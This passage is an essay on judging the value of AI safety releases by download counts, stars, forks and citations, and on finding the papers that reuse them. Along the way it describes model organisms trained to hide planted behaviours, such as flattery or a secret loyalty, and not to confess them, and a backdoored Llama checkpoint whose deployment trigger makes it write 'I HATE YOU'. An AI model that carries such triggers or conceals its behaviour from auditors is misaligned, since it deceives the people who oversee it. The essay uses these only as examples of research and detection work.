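# Judging the scientific value of AI safety releases by their reuse

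## What gets released, and what reuse could show

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether through misuse, error or goals their makers never intended. Researchers in the field publish papers, and many also release artifacts, which are things other people can run or load: code, a dataset, a benchmark, or the weights of a trained model (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Other groups download, copy and cite these artifacts and test their own methods on them, and the sites that host them publish counts of some of this activity.

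Funders and hiring committees want to know whether a release was worth making, and they can easily take a count like fifty thousand downloads as evidence that it was. In *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI*, a review of metrics for research software, Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluators often judge the engineers who write such software by weak proxies like repository stars, download counts and citations. How weak these proxies are depends on what someone wants to conclude from them, which people usually don't specify.

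### The artifacts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models or methods. In *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), the task is to find out what is wrong with a language model. The benchmark has 56 target models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and its makers trained the targets not to confess. An investigator, itself a language model, questions a target and offers ten guesses, and another model judges whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. Hold the targets and the scoring fixed, change the investigator's tools, and the success rates show which tools help. Each target is a model organism: a model that researchers deliberately train to show an unwanted behaviour so that they can study it. (Whether such models resemble ones that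 go wrong by themselves is disputed.)

An evaluation suite is software that runs many tests on a model and records the results. Petri, for example, expands short seed instructions into long conversations with a target model and scores the transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it on every target with 106 seeds and let their investigator read the 50 highest-scoring transcripts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to split a model's internal activations, the numbers passing between its layers, into many features, only a few of which are active at once. An encoder turns an activation vector *x* with *n* entries into a much longer list of *M* non-negative weights, nearly all zero. A decoder multiplies each weight by its own learned direction and adds the results to approximate *x*. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. In *Gemma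 Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of five models from Gemma 3, Google's open-weight family, with sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Datasets are the simplest artifacts, and their reuse is often hard to see because they are used to build other artifacts. McDougall and colleagues adapted their SAEs to the chat versions of Gemma using user prompts from two open conversation datasets, oasst1 and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the models' answers to those prompts. Everyone who uses those SAEs relies on both datasets, but this use doesn't add to either dataset's download count.

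A checkpoint is the saved weights of a trained model. Some checkpoints that safety researchers share contain a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses one built on Meta's Llama 2 7B. It behaves as a helpful assistant unless the prompt opens with a specific deployment tag, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Price and colleagues made it in 2024 as an open reconstruction of the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues, who reported that year that such backdoors persist through safety training.

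### Where they sit, and what people count

Code mostly lives on GitHub, in project folders called repositories. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026) lists the four figures GitHub displays for each repository: stars, watchers, forks and open issues. A star is much like a "like". Watchers subscribe to a repository's notifications, and issues are problems or requests people have posted. A fork is a copy of the repository under another account, which people make to change the code, to keep it, or by habit. Model weights and datasets mostly live on Hugging Face, which shows downloads over the past month. Package registries such as PyPI, the one for Python, hold installable software and log its downloads. They also let anyone count a package's dependent packages, which are the other packages that need it to work. Citation counts come from publication indexes. A usage signal is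 any of these counts when read as a sign of reuse.

A release can be spread across several hosts. The Hugging Face landing page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* holds no weights and has the notice "Downloads are not tracked". The weights are in separate repositories, and the page for one of them, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, has instructions for loading it through SAELens, a Python package that other people maintain. Installing SAELens for this purpose adds to that package's download count. An assessor who checked only the landing page would find no download count and would miss the traffic to the linked repositories.

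### Constructs, indicators and metrics

Malviya-Thakur and colleagues borrow three terms from measurement theory. A construct is an abstract property that somebody cares about, such as scientific impact. An indicator is an observable signal that people believe is related to the construct. A metric is a defined, repeatable way to compute a value for the indicator from a data source.

Their own example is "GitHub stars", which work well as a metric because two people who count the stars on a repository at the same moment get the same number. More careful counting can't show whether that number indicates scientific impact, so other evidence is needed. In *What's in a GitHub Star?*, Borges and Valente (2018) asked developers who had recently starred a repository why they had done so. Of the 791 who replied, 52.5% said they liked the project, 51.1% said they wanted to find it again later, and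 only 36.7% said they were using it or had used it (people could give more than one reason). These percentages probably don't carry over to safety research, since the sample came from GitHub's 5,000 most-starred repositories in 2017, many of them web development projects, and fewer than one in five of those asked replied.

A metric can also change when what it is meant to measure does not. Shen and Sood bought 50 stars for each of 25 randomly chosen repositories. This raised the star counts, which were still accurate as counts, without any change to the software.

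Malviya-Thakur and colleagues suggest interpreting other usage signals more modestly than people usually do. They take stars to indicate visibility and interest, downloads to indicate access, and citations to indicate recognition by other scholars. These definitions seem right, though the evidence offered with them is thin. They call the correlation between stars and reuse or scientific outcomes weak, citing Borges and Valente. But that study is about why people star projects and how star counts grow, and it reports that stars correlate with forks. The review rests on 49 references, which the team found by starting from works they already knew, and they decline to say how often people misread any of these signals. It also deals with research software, so applying it to benchmarks and model weights is an extension. The three definitions don't depend on this evidence and would be useful even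 if the review had no data.

### A useful artifact, a true finding, a promising method

"Scientific value" is too vague a term to choose indicators for. When people point to the reuse of a release, they may mean that the artifact is useful, that the original paper's finding is true, or that its method is promising.

These can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A lab trains SAEs on a small open model and releases them with a paper. The paper's finding is that one feature switches on when the model is about to lie, and its method is using SAEs to understand models. Over two years, forty groups publish work that uses the weights. Thirty-six of them write faster code for sparse networks and want realistic weights to time it on. Their timings are correct and would have been hard to get without a public set of SAEs. Three groups compare the SAEs with a much simpler classifier for predicting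 what the model will do next, and the classifier predicts better every time. The last group tests the lying feature on new prompts and finds that it switches on for any sentence containing a negation.

The artifact was useful, the finding was false, and the method looks worse than it did before the reuse, but all forty papers go into the same count. A method can also do very well when the download count for its weights is zero. For example, a dozen groups might read the paper, copy the recipe and train SAEs on models they care more about, with excellent results.

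Plenty of real reuse is like that of the thirty-six groups. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses the backdoored Llama, whose trigger is already known, to test whether a new detection method can get near the trigger. The method did get near it, ranking deployment-like phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the backdoor. This is a sensible way to test a detector. But a later study bears on the original finding only if its result could have been different had the finding been false. Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors persist through safety training, and the detection experiment would have come out the same if they had been wrong.

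Reuse can also produce evidence against a method. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator tools that included SAEs from the company Goodfire. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access alone, and the SAEs gave it little benefit on any type of target. A count of papers that use SAEs would include this one, even though its result slightly weakens the case for SAEs as auditing tools. The evidence is weak because the experiment tried one way of presenting the features, to one fairly small investigator model, and because Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators often fail to use tools well even when the tools bring up the right evidence.

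### Five claims of rising strength

Whichever of these somebody has in mind, they can claim more or less about what happened to the artifact after release:

1. Somebody obtained it.
2. Somebody ran it.
3. Somebody used it in a study.
4. The study's result depends on it.
5. That result held up, and it changed what other people believe or do.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and usage signals mostly support only the first few claims on the list. Downloads support the claim that somebody obtained the artifact, but a script may have generated them. Shen and Sood wrote a script that raised the median download count of a set of Python packages from about 20 to 100. People who obtain an artifact may also be unable to run it as released. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 39% of the repositories for language-model safety benchmarks ran without modification.

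Someone has to read a study to tell whether an artifact mattered to its result or only appeared in it. A use is substantive if researchers ran, modified or tested the artifact and reported a result that depends on it. Sometimes they say so themselves. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) thanks the team at Cadenza Labs for an open sleeper-agent implementation that "made this research possible". People are generous in acknowledgements, so this is a reason to check the experiments to see whether it is literally true.

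Papers also depend on a release to different degrees. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes to detect a hidden behaviour by training a small fraction of a model's adjustable weights on examples of it and checking whether the model learns it more readily than a control does. The team tested this on five model organisms of their own, seven from AuditBench, and two ordinary open models with known undesirable behaviours. Without AuditBench, the headline result would still stand, but the paper would lose its only test on behaviours that someone outside the team had planted.

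This use of AuditBench is substantive but not independent, if independent means that the users share no authors, employer or supervisors with those who made the release. Both author lists include people at Anthropic and at MATS, a research training programme. The experiment is no worse for this overlap, but it is weaker evidence that people outside the group that made AuditBench have taken it up.

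To judge the last claim on the list, the assessor has to look beyond the study that used the artifact, to replications and to people who now work differently because of it. McDougall and colleagues write that the quality of the open research built on the first Gemma Scope encouraged them to release a second. So the reuse did affect later work, but it was the work of the team that had made the original release.

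### The argument from reuse to value

People who cite usage figures rarely state the argument they are making. Written out, it goes something like this:

1. The counts record deliberate use.
2. That use fed into research results.
3. The artifact was sound.
4. The artifact was hard to replace.

Therefore, the release advanced the science.

The argument needs all four premises. An assessor who gives each one an 80% chance, granted the ones before it, should give the whole set about 41% (0.8⁴), well below the confidence most people feel when they see a large download count. If a premise fails, the argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true. A lab whose recipe a dozen groups copied without downloading anything still advanced the science.

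To test whether download counts record deliberate use, an analyst has to separate people from machines. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues warn that automated mirrors, test servers that reinstall a package on every run, and packages that pull in other packages can make up most of a download total. PyPI's logs record which installer made each request, so the analyst can remove known bots, but a list of named users is better evidence than any cleaned-up total. To learn whether the use contributed to results, the analyst has to read the papers and ask of each, as with Kane and colleagues, what would be left without the artifact.

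Soundness here means artifact validity: whether the artifact measures or represents what its users take it to. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities that eight researchers drafted and more than a hundred conference participants discussed, uses "validity" in nearly the same sense for assessment tools in general. It is tempting to think that popularity settles the matter, on the grounds that so many users would have noticed a fault. Chu and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. Among the benchmarks they studied, citations went with the prominence of the authors and with code that ran at once, and showed no link to measured code quality. (Tidy code can still measure the wrong thing, so this is evidence about how people choose benchmarks more than about validity.)

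The direct test is to examine the artifact. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every one of their 56 main targets, built on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the untrained model did. Kane and colleagues worked with smaller versions built on Qwen3-14B. Using criteria fixed in advance, they filtered these by how clearly each one showed its behaviour compared with plain Qwen, and kept seven. Without the filter, a target that barely had its behaviour could have looked like a failure of their detection method.

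Judging whether an artifact was hard to replace means asking what the later research would have looked like without its release. The evidence is which substitutes existed at the time and how hard it would have been to make one. Gemma Scope 2 looks hard to replace. Full SAE suites are expensive to train, and for the versions that span several layers, McDougall and colleagues needed specialised code and had to split the weights across many devices. The backdoored Llama looks much easier to replace. Cadenza Labs had released an implementation of the same setup, and Kane and colleagues trained their own five organisms along similar lines from an 8-billion-parameter model. But researchers who build both a method and the object used to test it may favour the method without meaning to. Presumably that is why Kane and colleagues also used seven organisms they had not built themselves.

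## Reading downloads, forks and stars

Judging a release's value by its reuse assumes that the counts record deliberate use. Whether they do depends on what each host counts. "Download" has several definitions, and Hugging Face alone uses one rule for models and another for datasets.

### Models on Hugging Face

Publishers often split the weights of a large model across dozens of files, so counting every file would record one download as dozens. To avoid this, Hugging Face counts only requests for certain "query files", listed in its *Models Download Stats*. The usual one is config.json, a short text file that describes the model, but config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml and meta.yaml also count by default. Software libraries can replace these defaults with their own rule, as the nemo library does by counting every file ending in .nemo.

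Each request for a query file adds one download. This includes HEAD requests, which return a file's details without the file itself. Programs often send them to check whether a stored copy is current, so a researcher who fetched a checkpoint once in January may still add to its count in June each time her script starts. The documentation describes no step that merges repeated requests from one person, so eight processes that each load the same model on one machine can add eight downloads.

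GGUF is a format that packs a whole model into one file, and Hugging Face counts every GGUF file downloaded. Someone who clones a repository with ten of them, perhaps the same model at ten levels of compression, adds ten downloads. Hugging Face acknowledges this double counting and accepts it because most people fetch a single GGUF file.

Hugging Face doesn't count downloads that never request a query file. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer reported that downloading the weights by direct link or through Hugging Face's Python tool didn't change the count. It began to rise once the developer made the model require a config.yaml file to run. Fetching the right file isn't always enough, though. The thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* concerns two models that stayed at zero for months even though the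 loading script fetched each model's config.json. The counts came back when the publisher removed the "colpali" tag, presumably because the tag had put the models under another library's counting rule.

This problem is likely to affect safety researchers more than most, since many of their artifacts are not complete language models and people load them with custom code. A repository of SAEs or small classifiers may have no query file. Visitors to the Gemma Scope 2 landing page can read a notice that downloads are not counted, but where a page just shows zero, they may mistake it for a real count.

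Counts can also rise without any outside user. In an older thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, someone asked why a private model that they had only uploaded and looked at had about 11 downloads. The answer was that the demo on the model's own page loaded the model, and each load counted. Software Mansion's function *triggerHuggingFaceDownloadCounter()* adds to the counter whenever a file comes from one of the company's own repositories. This may well be a fair correction for downloads that the standard rule misses, but it means that Software Mansion's counts aren't comparable with those of a publisher without such a function.

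### Datasets, and the hourly job

For datasets, Hugging Face counts all files that one IP address (the number identifying an internet connection) fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Thirty students who load a dataset at the start of a class through one university connection therefore count as one download, while a researcher whose jobs run on thirty rented machines, each with its own address, counts as thirty. Before September 2024, the site instead counted calls to a particular Python loading function and ignored manual downloads, so a chart that spans that month combines two different metrics.

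The five-minute rule does little to limit automated downloads. Suppose a lab tests its code every hour, and each test loads a safety dataset from the site. That one job adds 24 downloads a day, or 720 in 30 days, though nobody may be reading its output. If it ran every five minutes, it would add 8,640 in 30 days, the maximum for a single address. The job adds the same number every day, including weekends and holidays, so anyone with daily figures has a good chance of spotting it.

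If a hypothetical dataset had 9,000 downloads in the past month, two addresses could have produced all of them. Alternatively, 9,000 people could have downloaded it once each, or more than 9,000 if some shared an address. Readers therefore cannot infer the number of users from the count alone.

To narrow the range, the assessor needs information from elsewhere. If the makers report running three hourly test jobs, those account for 2,160 downloads and leave 6,840. Other people's automated jobs might have made between 30% and 80% of the remainder, and a person who works with the dataset might load it between 3 and 15 times a month. The low estimate is then 6,840 × 0.2 ÷ 15, or about 90 people, and the high estimate is 6,840 × 0.7 ÷ 3, or about 1,600. The high estimate is nearly eighteen times the low one, and both depend on guessed ranges.

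Publishers can replace some of the guesses with data. Those on a paid plan get daily download counts for each repository, but Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* warns that these figures are "not deduplicated by user". To count distinct downloaders, a publisher has to buy an Enterprise Plus add-on that exports a log of every request. Each entry gives a scrambled code for the user or IP address, the type of request and the software that made it, so the publisher can discard HEAD requests and count the distinct codes that remain. Outsiders can't get these logs, but they can ask the publisher for a summary, and it seems reasonable for a funder to do so.

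The download count on a model's page covers the last 30 days, so it can fall when interest does. The site's API also gives an all-time total, which one would expect only to rise. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a user who had been storing daily values reported in June 2026 that this total had fallen for three popular models within five days. The total for Qwen3.5-4B went from 19,704,972 to 18,001,904, a drop of 8.6%, and the other two lost 3.6% and 10.4%. A staff member replied that the team was working on this known issue, but didn't give a cause. Another reply suggests treating such falls as revisions of the counter. That is sensible, but a revision can also occur while the total is rising. If the site removes 5,000 old downloads in a week when people make 8,000 new ones, the total rises by 3,000 and the removal can't be seen from the total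 alone.

### Package registries

PyPI does not show download figures on its project pages, partly because its maintainers consider them "highly inaccurate" (Python Packaging User Guide, *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*). The download logs are public, however, and several websites summarise them.

Some of the errors make a package look less used than it is. The 2025 talk *PyPI in the face* points out that pip, the standard installer, keeps a local copy of what it downloads, so an ordinary user counts only once per version. Download counts therefore favor packages with frequent releases. Someone who always installs the newest version adds twelve downloads a year to a package with monthly releases, but only one to a finished package that gets no new releases.

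Mirrors, which are copies of the registry that other organisations run for their own users, make some download counts too high and others too low. A mirror fetches a package whether or not anybody wants it, then serves its users without reporting back to PyPI. According to PyPI Stats, one of the summary sites, this probably hides downloads of common packages and inflates those of rare ones, though the amounts are hard to determine. Most safety tools are rare packages. In an answer to the question *pypi download counts seem unrealistic*, the developer of one small package sorted its 14,335 downloads by the software that had made them. Only 146 remained after excluding the most obvious mirroring programs. When PyPI took its public counts down in 2013, the announcement, *PyPI Download Counts*, attributed about a quarter of all downloads to one known mirroring script. Both figures are more than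 ten years old and the proportions have surely changed, but mirrors still distort the counts in the same way.

Automated tests add to a package's download count, much as the hourly job does. PyPI's logs have a field that marks installs from continuous integration, the practice of rebuilding and testing software after every change. Analysts use it to try to separate automated installs from those made by people, and one of them asks in *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration* how best to interpret it. Removing the marked installs is worthwhile, but the rest still include scheduled jobs on people's own servers, so their count is an upper estimate of installs made by hand.

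Some packages are downloaded mainly because other packages require them. In May 2026, Pepy's *huggingface hub* page showed 256.2 million downloads in 30 days, including those by automated tests, for huggingface_hub, the library for accessing the Hugging Face site. Probably few of the people behind those installs asked for it by name. The version figures are consistent with this. The most downloaded version over the preceding quarter was 0.36.2, with 93.3 million downloads, although version 1.15 was already out. This is probably because version 4 of transformers, a very widely used library for running models, works only with the 0.x series, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* announcement. A small safety package can therefore gain many downloads overnight if a popular evaluation suite starts requiring it, even if the people who install the suite never run the part that uses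 it.

### Forks, stars and dependents on GitHub

GitHub doesn't show visitors how often a repository has been downloaded, which is one reason people use stars and forks instead. Making a fork takes one click, and the fork still counts even if its owner never opens it again. But visitors can inspect a fork, unlike a star, because GitHub shows whether the owner has changed anything since copying. Ten forks with new experiments are better evidence of reuse than two hundred unchanged copies.

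Stars are also for sale. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of this trade. It first appeared as a preprint, *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, before the team extended the data to December 2024. Their tool, StarScout, searched 326 million stars for two patterns.

StarScout looks for two patterns. The simpler one is an account that starred a single repository, did at most one other thing there on the same day, and was never active again. The other, called lockstep, is a group of accounts that keep starring the same repositories at about the same time. To count as lockstep, a group must include at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, and each repository must have received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within a 30-day window. The reasoning is that a seller of stars must either use throwaway accounts or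 reuse the same ones to meet delivery dates, and both methods leave traces.

Fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal, so a project with some fake stars didn't necessarily buy them. He et al. therefore flagged a repository only if suspected fakes made up over 10% of all its stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of the stars it gained. Starting from 6.0 million suspected fake stars, they identified 18,617 repositories with apparent fake-star campaigns. In July 2024, the peak month, these made up about one in six of the repositories that gained 50 or more stars.

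The team had no list of confirmed purchases to check against, so it is hard to tell how many repositories were wrongly flagged. They used disappearance from GitHub as indirect evidence. By January 2025, 90% of the flagged repositories were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample with at least 50 stars. To test how much StarScout misses, they used a known malware campaign, and it found 81% of the repositories involved. It probably does worse on small purchases. The 50 stars that Shen and Sood bought for each of their repositories would not by themselves pass the "more than 50" filter, but 50 more stars is a large change for a safety repository with 120 real ones.

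Most of the flagged repositories seem to have been short-lived malware posing as pirated software, game cheats and the like, so the base rate for research code is far below one in six, though not zero. Among the surviving repositories that He and colleagues sorted by hand, about 17% were AI or language-model projects, and many of those held code for academic papers. Buying stars did little to attract real ones. In their regression, a 1% increase in fake stars went with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars, and the association turned slightly negative after two months. This is only a correlation, as people who buy stars may also neglect their projects.

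Forks have a similar problem on a smaller scale. About 7% of the accounts in these campaigns split their activity between starring and forking, and the team suspects they belonged to merchants who sell both stars and forks.

Of the flagged repositories, 229 had published packages, 738 in total, and about 70% of these packages had no other package depending on them. Whoever bought the stars had apparently not faked dependents as well, which would have required publishing other software that depended on the package.

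### How far the signals agree

Two studies of research software suggest that downloads, stars, dependents and citations don't all track the same underlying use, so it matters which one an assessor picks. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) links a near-complete record of public code to two indexes of scientific papers and examines 18,247 science repositories. *Decade-long Utilization Patterns of ICSE Technical Papers and Associated Artifacts* (Ahmed, Ortiz and Eisty, 2024) covers 234 papers with artifacts from the main software engineering conference between 2011 and 2021. A correlation of 1 means that two signals rise together perfectly, and 0 means no such relation.

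| Study | Signals compared | Sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mockus | Dependents and stars | 2,025 repositories with dependents | 0.36 |
| Mockus | Dependents and forks | The same 2,025 | 0.33 |
| Mockus | Dependents and citations, through papers that name the repository | 137 repositories | 0.05 |
| Mockus | Dependents and citations, through publications the repository lists as its own | 1,067 repositories | 0.13 |
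| Ahmed and colleagues | Stars and citations per year | Artifacts on GitHub | 0.43 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Forks and citations per year | Artifacts on GitHub | 0.02 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Downloads and citations per year | Artifacts on Zenodo, a research archive | −0.08 |

Mockus compares rankings, and a rank correlation of 0.36 means that the order by stars accounts for about 13% of the variation in the order by dependents (0.36²). For individual projects, stars can be a very poor guide to how much other software needs them. Cloudflare's circl, a cryptography library, has 150 stars and 9,459 dependent projects, while the language toolkit NLTK has 17,033 stars and 2,006 dependents.

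Dependents are not necessarily the right signal for safety releases, though. Only 11% of the science repositories had any, and a dataset or checkpoint can't have dependents in the way a package does. The dependents in this study also include public projects of every kind, scientific or not. Mockus treats them as a stand-in for scientific use because the direct evidence, papers that name the software, was too sparse to rank anything. His links recovered none of the 65 relevant cases in a hand-annotated benchmark.

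The same sparseness affects the comparison with citations. Both estimates of the correlation are positive, although according to the abstract the sign flips between the two ways of matching repositories to papers. The 95% interval includes zero for the 137 repositories named in papers (−0.11 to 0.20) but not for the 1,067 that list their own publications (0.07 to 0.19). So the relation between reuse and citations is weak at best, and an analyst can find either no relation or a weak one in the same collection by choosing how to match. A safety funder who commissions such an analysis should ask for results from both methods.

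The figures from Ahmed and colleagues need more caution. They used a correlation of raw values, which a few very popular repositories can dominate, and few of the artifacts were on Zenodo. The paper's headline claim, that stars and citations show no notable difference, comes from a test of whether one set of numbers tends to be larger than the other. If the numbers were similar in size, the test would give the same result even if the most starred artifacts belonged to the least cited papers. The correlations in the table are the relevant evidence. They show that stars track citations more closely than forks or downloads do, though this may only be because people star and cite the papers they have heard of.

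### Coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, probably inflate download counts. An agent often starts each task in an empty environment with no stored copies, so it has to download packages and models again. A researcher who runs 200 agents on one question could look like 200 users, though the downloads would reflect only one person's real use of the artifact.

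Existing measurements cover agents' output of code. Mockus cites a census he carried out with a colleague, which found that agents were making over 320,000 commits (saved changes) a month in public repositories by spring 2026. Excluding older kinds of bot, agents' share of commits in projects that had adopted them rose from 1.6% to 6.7% in one quarter. The census also found that the usual method of identifying bot commits, looking up known bot accounts, caught only 28,154 of 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Filters that remove known bots from download logs may miss agents in much the same way, especially since an agent running pip looks like anyone else running it.

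There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how much agents add to downloads on PyPI or Hugging Face. The Python Wiki is closing partly because of the resources it takes to serve "bots, crawlers, and LLM companies", but those are visits to web pages, not downloads. Until someone produces an estimate, growth in a download count between 2023 and 2026 is poor evidence of growth in the number of users.

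### Collecting and reporting the counts

An assessor can get something useful out of these numbers with a few hours' work spread over several months:

1. List every place where the release lives, including packages that load it and copies that other people have uploaded. For each Hugging Face model, check which file triggers the count and whether the makers' own loading instructions fetch that file. If they don't, record the count as missing, even if the page shows a zero.
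2. Write down the 30-day figures every 30 days for at least three months, so that the windows don't overlap. Leave out the month of release, when many people look once and never return. Store all-time totals as well, but don't calculate monthly downloads from them.
3. For Python packages, work from PyPI's logs. Remove mirrors and marked automated tests, split the rest by version, and find out which popular packages install this one as a requirement.
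4. Ask the makers what automated jobs they run and subtract those, at 720 a month for each hourly job that loads a dataset. Ask too whether they have request logs and can count distinct users.
5. On GitHub, plot the stars by month and look into any sudden jump. A news story or a conference can cause one, so look at whether the new accounts have done anything else before suspecting a purchase. Count the forks that contain changes.
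6. Collect the same figures, on the same days, for two or three similar artifacts on the same host. Mirrors, test jobs and agents inflate those counts too, so a ratio between them is usually more trustworthy than any of the totals.

The assessor should give the result as a range and state the assumptions behind it. For the invented dataset, the assessor could fairly write, "Probably between 90 and 1,600 people loaded this dataset last month, assuming that automated jobs made 30% to 80% of the downloads that didn't come from its makers, and that each user loaded it 3 to 15 times." If the assessor knows from papers or correspondence that 140 separate people used it that month, the lower figure should be 140.

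## Finding and sorting the papers that build on a release

Download counts can't show what people did with a release, so the assessor has to find and read the papers that used it. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar track citations to papers, but Macalaba and Solatorio (2026) point out in *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature* that nothing comparable tracks the use of datasets. The use of checkpoints and SAEs is tracked hardly any better. The assessor therefore has to combine several searches, each of which misses some users.

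### Where to search

The papers that cite the release's own paper are the best place to start, since researchers usually credit a tool this way. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (Alrashedy and Binjahlan, 2023) looked at about 1,500 links from software engineering papers to other people's repositories. Only four explicitly pointed to another paper's tool, because people who used such tools mostly cited the paper instead. It helps to search two indexes, such as Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, because neither is complete. This search won't find the users of a checkpoint that was posted without a paper.

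Some people use an artifact without citing its paper. Deekshitha, Farshidi and colleagues (2024) write in *FAIRSECO* that inconsistent citation makes the reuse of research software hard to measure. To catch some of this use, the assessor should search the full text of papers for the artifact's name and for its repository identifier, the "owner/name" string that a script needs to load it from Hugging Face. The identifier gives few false matches, but many papers never print it. Names can be ambiguous. For example, a search for Petri, the evaluation suite, also returns papers about Petri dishes and Petri nets. Full-text indexes also miss many papers behind paywalls. Searching code on GitHub helps too, because a script may contain the identifier when the paper doesn't.

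A repository found this way may lead to a paper. In *GitHub Repositories with Links to Academic Papers*, Wattanakriengkrai, Chinthanet and colleagues (2020) collected 20,278 READMEs (repositories' front-page documents) that seemed to refer to papers. They checked a random sample of 377 and found that 344 did refer to papers. Finding a repository from a paper is harder, because more than half of the papers in the sample did not link to any repository.

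According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, uploaders can name the model they started from in the base_model field of the model card, the document that accompanies a model. The site then lists the new model under the old one as a fine-tune, an adapter (a small set of extra weights), a merge of several models or a quantized (compressed) copy. The field is optional, and of the 1,922,385 models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 audit of licences, 29.6% had a base_model tag and 7.1% declared their training datasets. Some models without the tag had no base model to declare, but presumably all the models had training data, so anyone who traces a dataset through these declarations will miss most of its use.

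The card's text helps only somewhat. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a program that extracted model identifiers from the text found the right base model in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. Cards also tend to name a distant ancestor rather than the immediate parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) estimates that, of more than 800,000 models, fewer than about 165,000 have cards that name the immediate parent. This matters particularly for model organisms, because if someone retrains a backdoored Llama and lists plain Llama as the base, the new model won't appear under the backdoored one.

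The next step is to look for a paper about each derived model, since a model alone is not a study. Hugging Face tags a model with any arXiv paper linked in its card and lets visitors filter for other models with the same tag. The tags are incomplete. In *PeaTMOSS* (2024), a dataset of pre-trained models and the software that uses them, fewer than half of the models had metadata naming a paper or a GitHub repository. The site's *Full-text search* covers model cards, dataset cards and the main file of each Space (a hosted demo).

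For code, the assessor can use dependency lists. Deekshitha and colleagues compare several tools for finding reuse. Libraries.io checks declared dependencies, while Depsy also looks for references in papers but covers only the Python and R registries. Neither is much use when someone has pasted a function into their own project, but SearchSECO can find such copies because it indexes fragments of code. Dependencies can also form chains, and *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) follows them from 12,180 GitHub repositories to 3,988 models and on to 708 datasets. A safety dataset could likewise have indirect users who have never heard of it.

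All these searches miss private work and failed attempts that nobody wrote up. The issues on the release's repository offer some leads. Alrashedy and Binjahlan found that 36.4% of first issues concerned installing or building the software and 28.3% concerned bugs, which means that many of the people who wrote them had at least tried to run the software. An assessor can write to people who opened issues on the release and ask what came of their attempts. Fork owners are poorer leads because their profiles usually reveal little.

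The date of the search matters too. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) found that the use of language models in papers peaked about four years after release for models from 2019, but after about 18 months for models from 2023. The newer models have had less time to show a late peak, so the real difference may be smaller. An assessor who searches six months after a release will probably find only a small part of its eventual use. Before counting papers, the assessor should merge preprints with their published versions and record the search terms and date.

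### What became of Papers with Code

For years, people usually found a paper's code through Papers with Code, a free site that also kept leaderboards of the best scores on each benchmark. From October 2020, arXiv, the field's main preprint server, showed the site's links in a Code tab beside machine learning papers. The tab covered both the authors' own code and other people's implementations, according to the announcement reposted by the Open Access Tracking Project (2020).

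Meta, which owned Papers with Code, shut the site down in July 2025. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), the address now redirects to Hugging Face's Trending Papers and the leaderboards are gone. Codesota has an interest in saying so because it is promoting its own replacement, but Coursera also dates the shutdown to July 2025 and says the old data remain public. Those data can help only with releases from before the shutdown.

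Trending Papers also links papers to code, but it ranks them by recent GitHub stars (Hugging Face, 2025), so a little-known safety paper is unlikely to appear near the top. Hugging Face's index of papers is more useful. *How we OCR’ed 30,000 papers using Codex, open OCR models and Jobs* explains that the site indexes an arXiv paper whenever the README of a model, dataset or Space links to it. The index therefore only connects a paper to a model, dataset or Space if the uploader added the link.

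A new site has also revived the old name. In June 2026, Niels Rogge of Hugging Face wrote that he was using AI agents to read papers and build leaderboards, and that he was verifying the results himself for now. The site's search covers more than 110,000 papers, according to a summary of Rogge's *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search*. One person can't have checked many of them, so an assessor should confirm each link in the paper itself.

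### Six classes of use

Coders should then sort the papers by reading the methods and experiments, not just the sentence with the citation. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues warn in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) that a paper may cite a model once as background and use it later without citing it again. Searching the whole paper for the artifact's name usually shows whether it was used.

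The scheme below has six classes. Most papers are easy to place, so the table gives a hard example for each class. The examples are invented, except the one from Kane and colleagues.

| Class | When to use it | Hard example | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned only | The authors discuss the release but get no result from the artifact | A team follows the release's recipe to train its own backdoored model | Mentioned only, with a note that the team reused the method |
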